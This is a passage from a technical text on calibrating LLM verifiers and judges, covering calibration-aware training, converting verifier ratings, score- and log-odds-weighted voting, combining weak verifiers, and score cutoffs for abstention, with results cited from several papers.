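When a generative verifier reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of the verdict token is usually very close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. If the reasoning ends with "so the discount was applied incorrectly", a "No" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this explanation on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task, the model assigned its final decision a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision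 in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final decision token plays the same role in a verifier's verdict, although these tasks don't involve checking a proposed answer.

Temperature scaling could spread out saturated probabilities that differ only in their later decimal places, but this helps only if those differences carry information. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that judges with structured output had verdict probabilities above 0.999. For three Qwen3.5 models, these probabilities predicted whether the verdict was right worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.32 to 0.49. Temperature scaling can't raise these AUCs because it doesn't change the order of the probabilities.

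Averaging over many sampled checks gives a more graded score than a single check. If each check ends with a probability near 0 or 1, the average is close to the share of checks that accept the answer. The average reflects how much the outcome varies between chains of reasoning, which a single verdict token can't show. It still has to be recalibrated, because a verifier can consistently accept a wrong answer.

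Qi and colleagues instead extract signals from the reasoning, such as whether the individual checks agree with the final verdict, and combine them by logistic regression. On the Qwen3.5 models, this raised the AUC to between 0.56 and 0.70, which is still a weak signal. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) avoids repeated sampling by using linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a judge's internal representations as input.

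### Training for calibrated verdicts

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't correct a verifier's calibration. *SanSi* (2026) notes that with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability the model gives to the right option, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. If a verifier estimates that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, saying "correct" every time gets an average reward of 0.7, while saying it 70% of the time gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

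Calibration-aware training rewards a model for its stated probability as well as its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method in which a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward includes a Brier penalty, (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the true chance that the answer is correct is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = p. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calls a strictly proper score like this one the standard way to train for calibration.

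Yaldiz and colleagues train the decision token with its own cross-entropy loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision is right, and equal probabilities for all options if it is wrong. They train the reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy and ECE in percent. "Supervised" is a model trained to give the decision without reasoning.

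| | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3, ECE 6.0 | 83.8, ECE 14.8 | 82.4, ECE 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.8, ECE 4.3 | 94.4, ECE 4.9 | 95.6, ECE 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.1, ECE 3.9 | 88.8, ECE 10.7 | 88.5, ECE 7.1 |
| XSTest | 86.8, ECE 6.8 | 86.2, ECE 13.5 | 88.7, ECE 6.4 |

They chose checkpoints by their test results, so small differences mean little, but the added loss lowered the ECE on all four datasets. Some overconfidence remains by design because, in a decision between two options, the training target is 1 if the decision is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. A decision with probability p of being right therefore has an average target of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5, which makes the optimal confidence 0.9 when p = 0.8. At the 88.5% accuracy on OpenAI Moderation, confidence would be 5.8 points too high on average, which could account for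 most of the 7.1-point ECE.

A verifier can be recalibrated after such training. Yaldiz and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on part of the moderation data, which lowered this model's ECE on the rest from 7.1% to 3.8%. Platt scaling lowered it only to 6.2%.

### A verifier whose ratings need converting

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions, write out its reasoning and rate each solution from 0 to 10. Their reward uses a clamped version of the rating v,

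p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v,

which keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the logarithms stay moderate. Each solution contributes log p̂ to the reward if it is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it isn't.

If a solution is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest when p̂ = p. The optimal rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore (p − 0.1)/0.8, not p.

| True chance of being correct | Optimal rating |
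|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 or more | 10 |

Reading a rating of 7.5 as a 75% chance gives a probability five percentage points too high, even if the training worked perfectly. Using p̂ as the probability corrects this. At the ends of the scale, p̂ is only a bound, since every solution with a chance of 0.9 or more gets a 10.

Garg and colleagues publish a reliability plot for the verifier before and after training. Before training, most ratings were 10 and about half of the solutions were correct at every rating. Afterwards, the ratings were more spread out and accuracy was much closer to the line for perfect calibration, which runs from 0% at a rating of 0 to 100% at a rating of 10. The plot is good evidence of a large improvement, though they don't report an ECE. A verifier whose accuracy lay exactly on that line would be calibrated in the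 usual sense but wouldn't be maximising its reward. To do that, its accuracy at each rating v strictly between 0 and 10 would have to follow the flatter line 0.1 + 0.08v.

Training can also fail in a way that looks like good calibration. In a second stage with harder problems and code, the ratings bunched around 5, which is a safe choice when the verifier can't tell whether a solution is correct. Garg and colleagues responded by allowing longer reasoning and removing the hardest problems. Constant ratings can have an ECE of zero, as verifier A's did, so detecting this failure requires the histogram and the within-problem AUC.

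### When to measure again

A developer needs new labels after changing the generator, its prompt, the domain or the verifier's own prompt. When Weng and Huang asked Qwen3-VL-32B to reason before answering, its accuracy on denied events in natural videos fell by 23.5 points. On synthetic puzzles about hidden objects and switches, the same change raised its success rate from 9% to 100%. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that a reward should stay calibrated as the generator changes continually during training, and a developer can confirm this only by labelling new answers along the way.

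A small sample can show whether a full measurement is necessary. With 200 newly labelled answers to different problems, the accuracy has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so a signed error of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores that are too high on some answers can offset scores that are too low on others, leaving a small signed error, so the developer should also compare the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with their mean score.

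A developer may not need new labels when the mix of easy and hard problems changes. If the developer originally measured the accuracy at each score separately for easy and hard problems, they can reweight those accuracies to match the new mix. In the earlier example, reweighting lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.6 when three quarters of the answers with that score are for hard problems. The developer does need new labels when the new problems are harder than any in the original data.

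## Weighting votes by verifier score

Weighted voting uses both the verifier's scores and the number of samples that reach each answer, whereas best-of-n uses only the highest score and majority voting uses only the counts. In weighted voting, each sample votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its score, and the answer with the largest total wins. Because the weights are added together, changing the numerical values of the scores can change the result even when their order stays the same.

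In the best-of-4 example, Tim's two 34s scored 0.62 and 0.55, the 42 scored 0.58, and the 30 scored 0.20. The table gives each answer's total under each of three voting methods.

| Vote | Weight of a sample scored s | 34 | 42 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-weighted | s | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds-weighted | log(s/(1 − s)) | 0.69 | 0.32 | −1.39 |

All three return 34. Log-odds are negative for scores below 0.5, so another answer of 30 with a score of 0.20 would lower the total for 30 further. In a score-weighted vote, even a very low score raises its answer's total.

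Adding a constant c to every score adds 3c to the total for an answer with three samples but only c for an answer with one, so as c grows, the score-weighted vote approaches a plain majority vote. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant does not change which answer wins. The result therefore depends on the ratios between scores on the same problem, and those ratios depend on where the scale's zero is.

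Score-weighted voting is sensitive to a verifier that scores everything too high. If two samples should score 0.5 and 0.1 but the verifier gives them 0.9 and 0.5, the better sample gets 1.8 times the weight of the other instead of five times. A Bradley–Terry reward model is worse still, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect its training loss but can change the result of a score-weighted vote.

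### Deriving the best weight

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the weights that make the vote return the most probable answer given all the samples and their scores. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Before sampling, each of the m possible answers is equally likely to be the true one.
- Given the true answer, the samples are independent of one another.
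- The generator gives the true answer with probability b and each wrong answer with the same probability, (1 − b)/(m − 1).
- A sample's score depends only on whether that sample is correct.

Let f₁(s) be the probability that a correct sample scores s, and f₀(s) the probability that a wrong one does. If the true answer is a, the probability of the data is a product with one factor per sample: b × f₁(s) for each sample that answered a, and (1 − b)/(m − 1) × f₀(s) for each of the others.

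To compare candidate answers, divide each of these products by the product that would result if every sample were wrong. That divisor is the same for all candidates. The samples that didn't give a now contribute a factor of 1, and taking logarithms leaves a sum over the samples that did. Each has the weight

w(s) = log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + log(b/(1 − b)) + log(m − 1).

The first term comes from the verifier. Kuang and colleagues treat the other two as a single term for the generator's reliability, but it helps to split them differently. By Bayes' rule, the first two terms together are the log-odds that a sample with this score is correct on this problem. If the verifier's score p is calibrated on the problem, they equal the log-odds of p, written logit(p), and the weight becomes

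w = logit(p) + log(m − 1).

The weight is zero when p = 1/m. With two possible answers, any sample scored below 0.5 counts against its own answer. With ten, the cutoff is 0.1, so a sample with a 20% chance of being correct still counts in favour of its answer. This is because wrong samples would spread over nine answers, so any one wrong answer would rarely collect several votes. The constant log(m − 1) also pulls the vote towards the plain majority, for the same reason that adding a constant to the scores does.

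Weighting votes may not help even when the verifier is calibrated on the problem. For example, if the verifier gives every sample the problem's base rate, all the weights are equal, and the result is a plain majority vote as long as b is above 1/m.

### One good sample against three doubtful ones

Suppose a question has two possible answers. One sample gives A and scores 0.9, and three samples give B and score 0.35 each.

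| | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 1 | 3 | B |
| Sum of scores | 0.90 | 1.05 | B |
| Sum of log-odds | 2.20 | −1.86 | A |
| Sum of log-odds if B's samples score 0.7 | 2.20 | 2.54 | B |

If the scores are calibrated on this problem and the assumptions hold, the log-odds vote is right to choose A. With only two possible answers, a sample of B that has a 35% chance of being correct is evidence for A, at odds of 65 to 35. All four samples are therefore evidence for A, and together they give it a probability of about 98%. Summing the scores instead counts the three doubtful samples as support for B.

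In the last row, the verifier gives B's samples a score of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.35, and this miscalibration switches the log-odds vote to B. Best-of-4 would return A with either score, but correcting the vote requires a recalibration function that maps 0.7 to 0.35 and leaves 0.9 unchanged.

Some miscalibration does not affect the result of a vote. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same number, which leaves a vote between two possible answers unchanged. With more than two, it can change the result, because each vote's weight also includes log(m − 1), where m is the number of possible answers, and temperature scaling does not change that term.

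Subtracting 0.1 from every score also corrects the score-weighted vote in this example. A's total falls to 0.80 and B's to 0.75, so A wins.

### Fitting the weights to a generator and a verifier

Kuang and colleagues tested weights of this kind on every combination of seven PRMs and five generators: Mistral-7B, two Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek reasoning models, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. They sampled 32 answers to each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, then fitted the weights on 1,000 problems and tested them on the rest. For MATH500, they sampled 112 answers per problem, fitted on 100 problems and tested on 400.

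Their simplest method fits one number, a zero point c. A sample with score s gets a weight of logit(s) − logit(c) in one version and s − c in another, so samples that score below c count against their answers. For a calibrated verifier and m possible answers, c = 1/m would give the derived weight. A higher c can compensate for a verifier whose scores are too high, so choosing c on labelled problems is a limited form of recalibration.

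On average over the 35 combinations, the log-odds version surpassed score-weighted voting with about 37% of the compute on MATH and 21% on MATH500. If compute is proportional to the number of samples, that is roughly 12 samples instead of 32 on MATH and 24 instead of 112 on MATH500. When both methods use all the samples, the difference in accuracy depends heavily on the PRM. The table shows accuracy percentages on MATH with 32 samples, averaged over the generators, for the five PRMs whose results Kuang and colleagues list separately.

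| PRM | Plain majority | Best-of-32 | Score-weighted | Log-odds with fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 55.8 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 55.8 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 55.8 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 55.8 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 57.5 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

With Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral, fitting c raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.2%. With Qwen2.5-PRM800K it achieved nothing, and no vote with that PRM was more than half a point better than ignoring the PRM altogether. (A plain majority ignores the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The Skywork figures probably come from a slightly different set of answers.)

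The gains also vary across generators. With Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral, the two DeepSeek models gained 5.4 and 6.3 points over score-weighted voting, while the other three gained between 0.7 and 1.9. On MATH500, the average gains for the five PRMs ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and four of the five were below one point, which is four problems on that test set.

Kuang and colleagues argue that negative weights are necessary, because the best c was above zero for every generator. The log-odds version was bound to give this result, since they searched only values of c between 0 and 1. The s − c version is better evidence, because its c was consistently positive even though they searched from −1 to 1.

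Using a single c for all problems is a compromise, because b, m and the PRM's behaviour vary from problem to problem. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Kuang and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each problem, using the correct labels for that problem's samples. Accuracy with Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral rose from 61.2% to 64.5%. This can't be done in practice, because it requires already knowing which samples are correct.

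The best weights for individual problems differed greatly from one another and from the weights fitted to the whole dataset. Some of that variation must be noise, since each problem had at most 112 samples. When Kuang and colleagues trained a model to predict the best weights for a new problem, it fit even the training data poorly.

They also tried to estimate the derived formula directly, using smoothed score distributions to estimate f₁ and f₀, and the mean recalibrated score on each problem to estimate b. This usually did worse than fitting c. For most PRMs, the estimate of b was off by more than 0.2 on average. Estimating b as 0.7 when it is really 0.5 adds 0.85 to every weight, which moves the vote towards the plain majority on problems where the verifier should have more influence.

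### When adding up scores makes selection worse

Kim and colleagues found that weighting votes by their PRM's scores was less accurate on all five benchmarks than picking the answer the PRM scored highest. The table gives the results with 64 samples per problem and includes the small probe from the same experiments.

| | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
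| PRM, best-of-64 | 73.9 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 33.9 |
| PRM, score-weighted | 73.4 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
| Probe, best-of-64 | 74.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 33.4 |
| Probe, score-weighted | 75.0 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 32.1 |

Weighting votes by score erased 60% to 77% of the PRM's lead over the plain majority. This would be expected of a verifier that scores wrong answers well above zero, and Park and colleagues found this PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to be overoptimistic. Weighting helped the probe on the three easier benchmarks and hurt it on AIME and Omni-MATH. On one Omni-MATH problem, the probe gave its highest score to the only correct sample of 16, but that sample lost the weighted vote because no other sample gave the same answer.

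This evidence counts against adding up raw scores, but it doesn't rule out better weights. Kuang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same PRM with the same generator, and also found that score-weighted voting was worse than best-of-n (57.7% against 61.0%). Weighting votes by log-odds with a fitted zero point reached 62.8%. Kim and colleagues didn't test a weighting with a zero point.

With other verifiers, even summing the raw scores improves voting. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and used it to score 32 samples per problem from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

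| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Score-weighted voting came first on all four benchmarks, but its margins over the plain majority are small. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues' narrow error bars come from redrawing samples for the same problems, so they don't reflect the choice of problems.

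The two studies differ in whether the majority answer or the verifier's choice was more accurate. Here the majority beat best-of-32 on three of four benchmarks, so moving the verifier's choice towards the majority usually helped. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the PRM's first choice was up to 11 points better than the majority, so moving it towards the majority did harm. A developer can find out which case applies by comparing the majority answer with the verifier's first choice on a few hundred labelled problems.

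Whether weighted voting improves accuracy can also depend on the generator. When Kim and colleagues retrained the probe for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, weighted voting raised the model's accuracy from 23.9% to 33.8%. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME, the same change lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 50.9%.

Voting also requires a reliable way to tell when two answers are the same. If a program treats "34" and "$34.00" as different, it splits the votes for the correct answer. Kim and colleagues replaced their symbolic checker on Omni-MATH with a measure of text similarity that agreed with it on 89% of pairs, and the accuracy of the probe's weighted vote dropped from 32.1% to 30.1%. With random judgments of whether answers matched, accuracy dropped to 24.6%, barely above the 24.3% for a single answer. Plain best-of-n avoids this problem because it never groups answers.

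### When the same mistake keeps coming back

The derivation assumes that wrong samples spread evenly over the wrong answers, but in practice they often cluster. A generator that tends to miss the word "each" will often return 42 for Tim's problem. If it returns 42 more often than 34, a larger sample makes the plain majority more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the generator returns the correct answer, 34, on 30% of attempts, 42 on 50%, and various other answers on the remaining 20%. If we knew how often it made each mistake, we could replace the common probability (1 − b)/(m − 1) in the derivation with the actual probability of each mistake. A sample of 42 would then have the weight log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + log(0.3/0.5), so it would count against 42 unless f₁(s)/f₀(s) exceeded 5/3. But making this correction requires already knowing that 42 is wrong.

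The verifier's errors can recur too, which breaks the assumption that a score depends only on whether its sample is correct. Suppose there are two possible answers and ten samples of 42 score 0.7 each. The log-odds vote adds up ten weights of 0.85, giving odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of 42. If the verifier overlooks the same word every time, the ten scores contain no more information than one, and the odds should still be 7 to 3. Calibrating each score individually can't correct this, because the error comes from treating the scores as independent evidence.

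One of the two kinds of penalty researchers have proposed is the negative weights of Kuang and colleagues. These stop a recurring mistake from accumulating support as long as the verifier gives it low scores, but they make no difference if the verifier shares the generator's blind spot and scores the mistake highly.

The other penalty is part of a rule called pessimistic verification, which Montgomery and colleagues also tested. It averages the scores of the samples that gave an answer, then subtracts an amount that is larger for answers with few samples:

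total for a = mean score of a − α × ln(N)/(nₐ + 1),

where N is the number of samples, nₐ is the number that gave answer a, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0, the answer with the highest mean score wins. With a very large α, the rule becomes a plain majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5.

With 32 samples, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that only one sample gave, 0.35 if four gave it and 0.10 if sixteen did. Going from sixteen to all 32 lowers the penalty by only 0.05, whereas it would double a sum of log-odds. The penalty mainly guards against the opposite error, where one wrong sample happens to get a very high score.

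The guard can also reject a correct answer that few samples reach. For example, a single correct sample's score of 0.95 drops to 0.08 after the penalty, so it loses to a wrong answer with 16 samples, whose mean score of 0.3 drops only to 0.20. In the Omni-MATH example, where only one of 16 samples found the correct answer, that answer would have faced a similar penalty.

Pessimistic verification was within 0.6 points of score-weighted voting on all four benchmarks. Its advantage is that adding a constant to all the scores on a problem doesn't change the winner, because every mean rises equally. That suits verifiers trained on comparisons, including the one Montgomery and colleagues built. Multiplying the scores can change the winner, because it changes their size relative to the penalty, so α needs adjusting for each verifier.

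### What predicts the gain from weighting

Weighted voting can also work without a separate verifier, if the generator judges its own answers. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, using nine open models and about 17,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They compared four ways to obtain a confidence score and examined whether calibration predicted which would improve voting most.

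Three of the four scores come from a short prompt after the answer. For the first, the model states a confidence of 0 or 1. For the second, it states a number from 0 to 100. The third is the probability it assigns to the token "1". The fourth score is the average probability per token that the model gave to its own response. The last column of the table shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote with ten samples needed to match a plain majority vote.

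| Source of the confidence | ECE after temperature scaling | Pairs ordered correctly within a question | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The method with the best-calibrated confidence was the least useful. Ranking the four methods by the share of pairs they ordered correctly, which is close to the within-problem AUC, gave the same order as ranking them by savings. Four methods are a small sample, and two of them had nearly equal savings, but the result agrees with the derivation, in which a score that doesn't vary within a problem adds nothing to a plain majority vote.

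The 46% saving means that ten weighted samples did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones. Accuracy improved by only 1.1% in relative terms, because at ten samples the unweighted majority vote was already gaining little from each additional sample.

The numerical values still matter despite these results. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted a sample with confidence s by exp(s/T), fitting the temperature T separately for each model and type of confidence on a tenth of the data. A very high T makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain majority vote, and a very low T gives almost all the weight to the most confident sample, as in best-of-n. Adding a constant to every confidence has no effect because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, but multiplying the confidences by a number above 1 has the same effect as lowering T. In score-weighted voting, multiplying every score by a positive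 constant has no effect, but adding a constant can change the result.

A poorly chosen T can make the method less accurate than a plain majority vote. With T = 1 and confidences from 0 to 100, a sample rated 95 has 148 times the weight of one rated 90, and accuracy with ten samples fell 1.4% below the plain majority. With probabilities between 0 and 1, T = 1 makes the weights too similar. The largest is at most 2.7 times the smallest, and the saving was 30%, against 46% with a fitted T. Choosing the most confident sample was 4.5% worse than a plain majority.

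A developer who fits T or c on labelled problems doesn't have to calibrate the scores first, because fitting either one adapts the weights to the scores' scale. But neither fitting nor recalibration improves the scores' discrimination.

### Combining several verifiers

The votes so far come from samples scored by one verifier. A developer can also have several verifiers vote on each sample, but then their scores need a common scale. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, point out that a score of 0.8 can mean different things for different verifiers. Some of the reward models they examined gave mostly very high or very low scores, and others spread theirs almost evenly. If one verifier's scores lie between 0.90 and 0.99 and another's between 0.1 and 0.9, most of the variation in their average will come from the second,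 even if it is the less accurate of the two.

Weaver combines up to 33 reward models and model judges. It first rescales each verifier's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This gives the scores the same range but does not calibrate them, since a rescaled 0.8 can still correspond to any success rate. Weaver therefore converts each score to accept or reject, using a threshold based on a small labelled set. It also drops verifiers that appear uninformative, such as those that accept nearly everything when only half of the answers are correct.

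The remaining verdicts can be weighted using each verifier's true positive rate T and false positive rate F. If the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, an acceptance adds log(T/F) to the answer's log-odds and a rejection adds log((1 − T)/(1 − F)). For example, if a lenient verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 rejects an answer and a strict one with T = 0.6 and F = 0.05 accepts it, the weights are −1.95 and +2.48. At a base rate of 0.5, the answer then has a 63% chance of being correct, whereas a simple average of the verdicts would give a tie.

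Weaver estimates T and F mostly without labels, from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers' errors are independent in this sense, the covariance of their verdicts is

b(1 − b)(T₁ − F₁)(T₂ − F₂),

where b is the base rate, which Weaver estimates from the small labelled set. Two verifiers that agree much more often than chance must therefore both be informative. With three or more verifiers, the pairwise agreements determine how informative each one is, except that they would look the same if every verifier were systematically wrong. To rule that out, the method has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance, which is another reason for dropping the poor ones.

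With 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. A plain majority vote reached 72.2%, and an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 91.9% of the questions.

The common scale accounts for a good part of this. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the reward models, the average was 79.0%. Setting the thresholds with labels for 1% of the data raised it to 84.5%, and using labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. The effect was largest on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% with the fixed threshold to 72.7% with labels for 5% of the data.

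The assumption of independent errors is as doubtful for verifiers as for samples. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the last, and they attribute this partly to verifiers sharing biases on hard questions. If ten verifiers all overlook the word "each", they will all accept Tim's 42, and a method that estimates accuracy from agreement will treat their shared mistake as evidence of reliability.

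## Score thresholds and abstention

Best-of-n and voting always return an answer, even when every candidate is poor. An application can instead set a cutoff and, when the score falls below it, decline to answer, pass the case to a person or a stronger model, or leave a generated solution out of a training set. There are three common ways to set the cutoff. The last row of the table refers to conformal risk control, a procedure that uses labelled examples to bound an average error rate.

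| Cutoff | What it requires | Effect of passing every score through one increasing function |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from costs | Scores that are calibrated near the cutoff | Decisions can change |
| Tuned on labelled answers | Labels, and scores that are comparable across problems | None, if the developer retunes |
| Set by conformal risk control | Labels, and new problems that resemble the labelled ones | None, if the developer repeats the procedure |

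### A cutoff computed from costs

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected value of p − (1 − p)λ, which is at least zero when

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 4 for each wrong answer, the score cutoff for answering is 0.8. If answers scored 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, returning them earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points per answer, which is worse than the 0 points earned by abstaining.

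Miscalibration does harm here only when it moves a score across the cutoff. If answers scored 0.99 are correct 90% of the time, the scores are overconfident, but returning the answers is still the right decision. When the score and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, the loss is (1 + λ) times the distance from the true probability to the cutoff, which is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the example.

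*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this cutoff to the confidence that ten language models stated in their own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the models' ECEs ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. For penalties of 10 and above, every model had a higher average payoff with the computed cutoff than when it decided for itself whether to answer. Gemini-3-Flash's payoff, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten payoffs were still negative, so never answering, which scores zero, would have been better.

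A developer can also state the rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the same formula solved for the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a version in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. The cutoff is then 0.75, the same as when a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining earns 0.

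Models often don't follow such rules. The models Wang and colleagues tested kept answering almost everything as the stated penalty rose to 100, where the cutoff is 0.99. Training on the rule doesn't necessarily fix this. An earlier method put a random target in each training prompt and rewarded the model accordingly, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that error rates stayed largely the same across targets. Applying the cutoff outside the model at least guarantees that the decision follows the score.

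### Error against share answered

Lowering the cutoff t from the top of the score range to the bottom traces a curve. The horizontal coordinate is the share of problems answered, P(S ≥ t), and the vertical coordinate is the share of those answers that are wrong, P(Y = 0 | S ≥ t). Some papers plot accuracy instead of error and call the share answered "coverage".

The curve depends only on how the scores rank answers across problems. Applying the same strictly increasing function f to every score leaves the curve unchanged, because S ≥ t exactly when f(S) ≥ f(t), so a cutoff of f(t) on the new scores selects the same answers as a cutoff of t on the old ones. Using different increasing functions for different problems can change the curve, because an answer to one problem can move above an answer to another.

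The invented reliability table from earlier illustrates this if we treat its 1,000 answers as answers to separate problems. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the scores but not the curve. The last column gives the total payoff when a wrong answer subtracts 2.

| Lowest score accepted | Same, after scaling | Share answered | Wrong among answered | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 40% | 19.0% | 172 |
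| 0.70 | 0.60 | 50% | 23.2% | 152 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% | 27.7% | 102 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 70% | 32.3% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 100% | 46.9% | −407 |

With λ = 2, the computed cutoff is 0.67. Using raw scores, the system accepts the answers scored 0.70, although only 60% of them are correct, and the payoff is 152. After scaling, those answers score 0.60, so the system rejects them and the payoff is 172. The ranking therefore determines which combinations of error rate and share answered are possible, and calibration matters only for using a formula to find the best one.

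Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. In the invented example, 53.1% of answers are correct, so a perfect ranking could answer 70% of problems with an error of 24.1%, about eight points lower than the table shows. In their experiments on image classifiers, temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE but left this gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered them. They advise against histogram binning for this purpose because it creates ties.

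Abstention requires comparing scores across problems, whereas best-of-n only compares answers to the same problem. Bulut's estimate of problem difficulty can't choose between two answers to the same problem, but its pooled AUC of 0.873 would make it quite useful for deciding which problems to answer. Conversely, a verifier could be excellent at best-of-n but useless for abstention if its scores are shifted by a different arbitrary amount on each problem.

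### Tuning the cutoff on labelled answers

To tune the cutoff instead of calculating it from the formula, the developer tries every cutoff on labelled answers and keeps the one with the highest payoff, or the one that lets the system answer the most problems within an error limit. On the invented data, this gives the payoff of 172 with either raw or scaled scores.

When the scores are rescaled, the cutoff has to change too. A developer might tune a cutoff of 0.85 on the raw scores, then add temperature scaling to make the displayed confidence more accurate. If the highest score is now 0.81, the system stops answering.

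Tuning a cutoff also fits it to noise in the data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests systems in which a cheap judge handles the cases it is confident about and a language model handles the rest. On six datasets, the best cutoff in hindsight matched the accuracy of the best language-model judge at 10% to 59% of its cost. When the cutoff and other choices were made using one half of the data, the system matched that judge on the other half only 46% to 64% of the time. The loss was between 0.2 and 1.8 points of accuracy with the best judge as the fallback, so tuning still worked reasonably well, but the results on the tuning data were too favourable.

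### Conformal risk control, step by step

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) combines weighted voting with a cutoff that has a guarantee. The method scores 16 chains of reasoning per problem and takes a weighted vote on the final answer. Its confidence in the winning answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If the scores themselves are the weights, Tim's 34 has a total of 1.17, the 42 has 0.58 and the 30 has 0.20, so the 34's share is 1.17/1.95 = 0.60.

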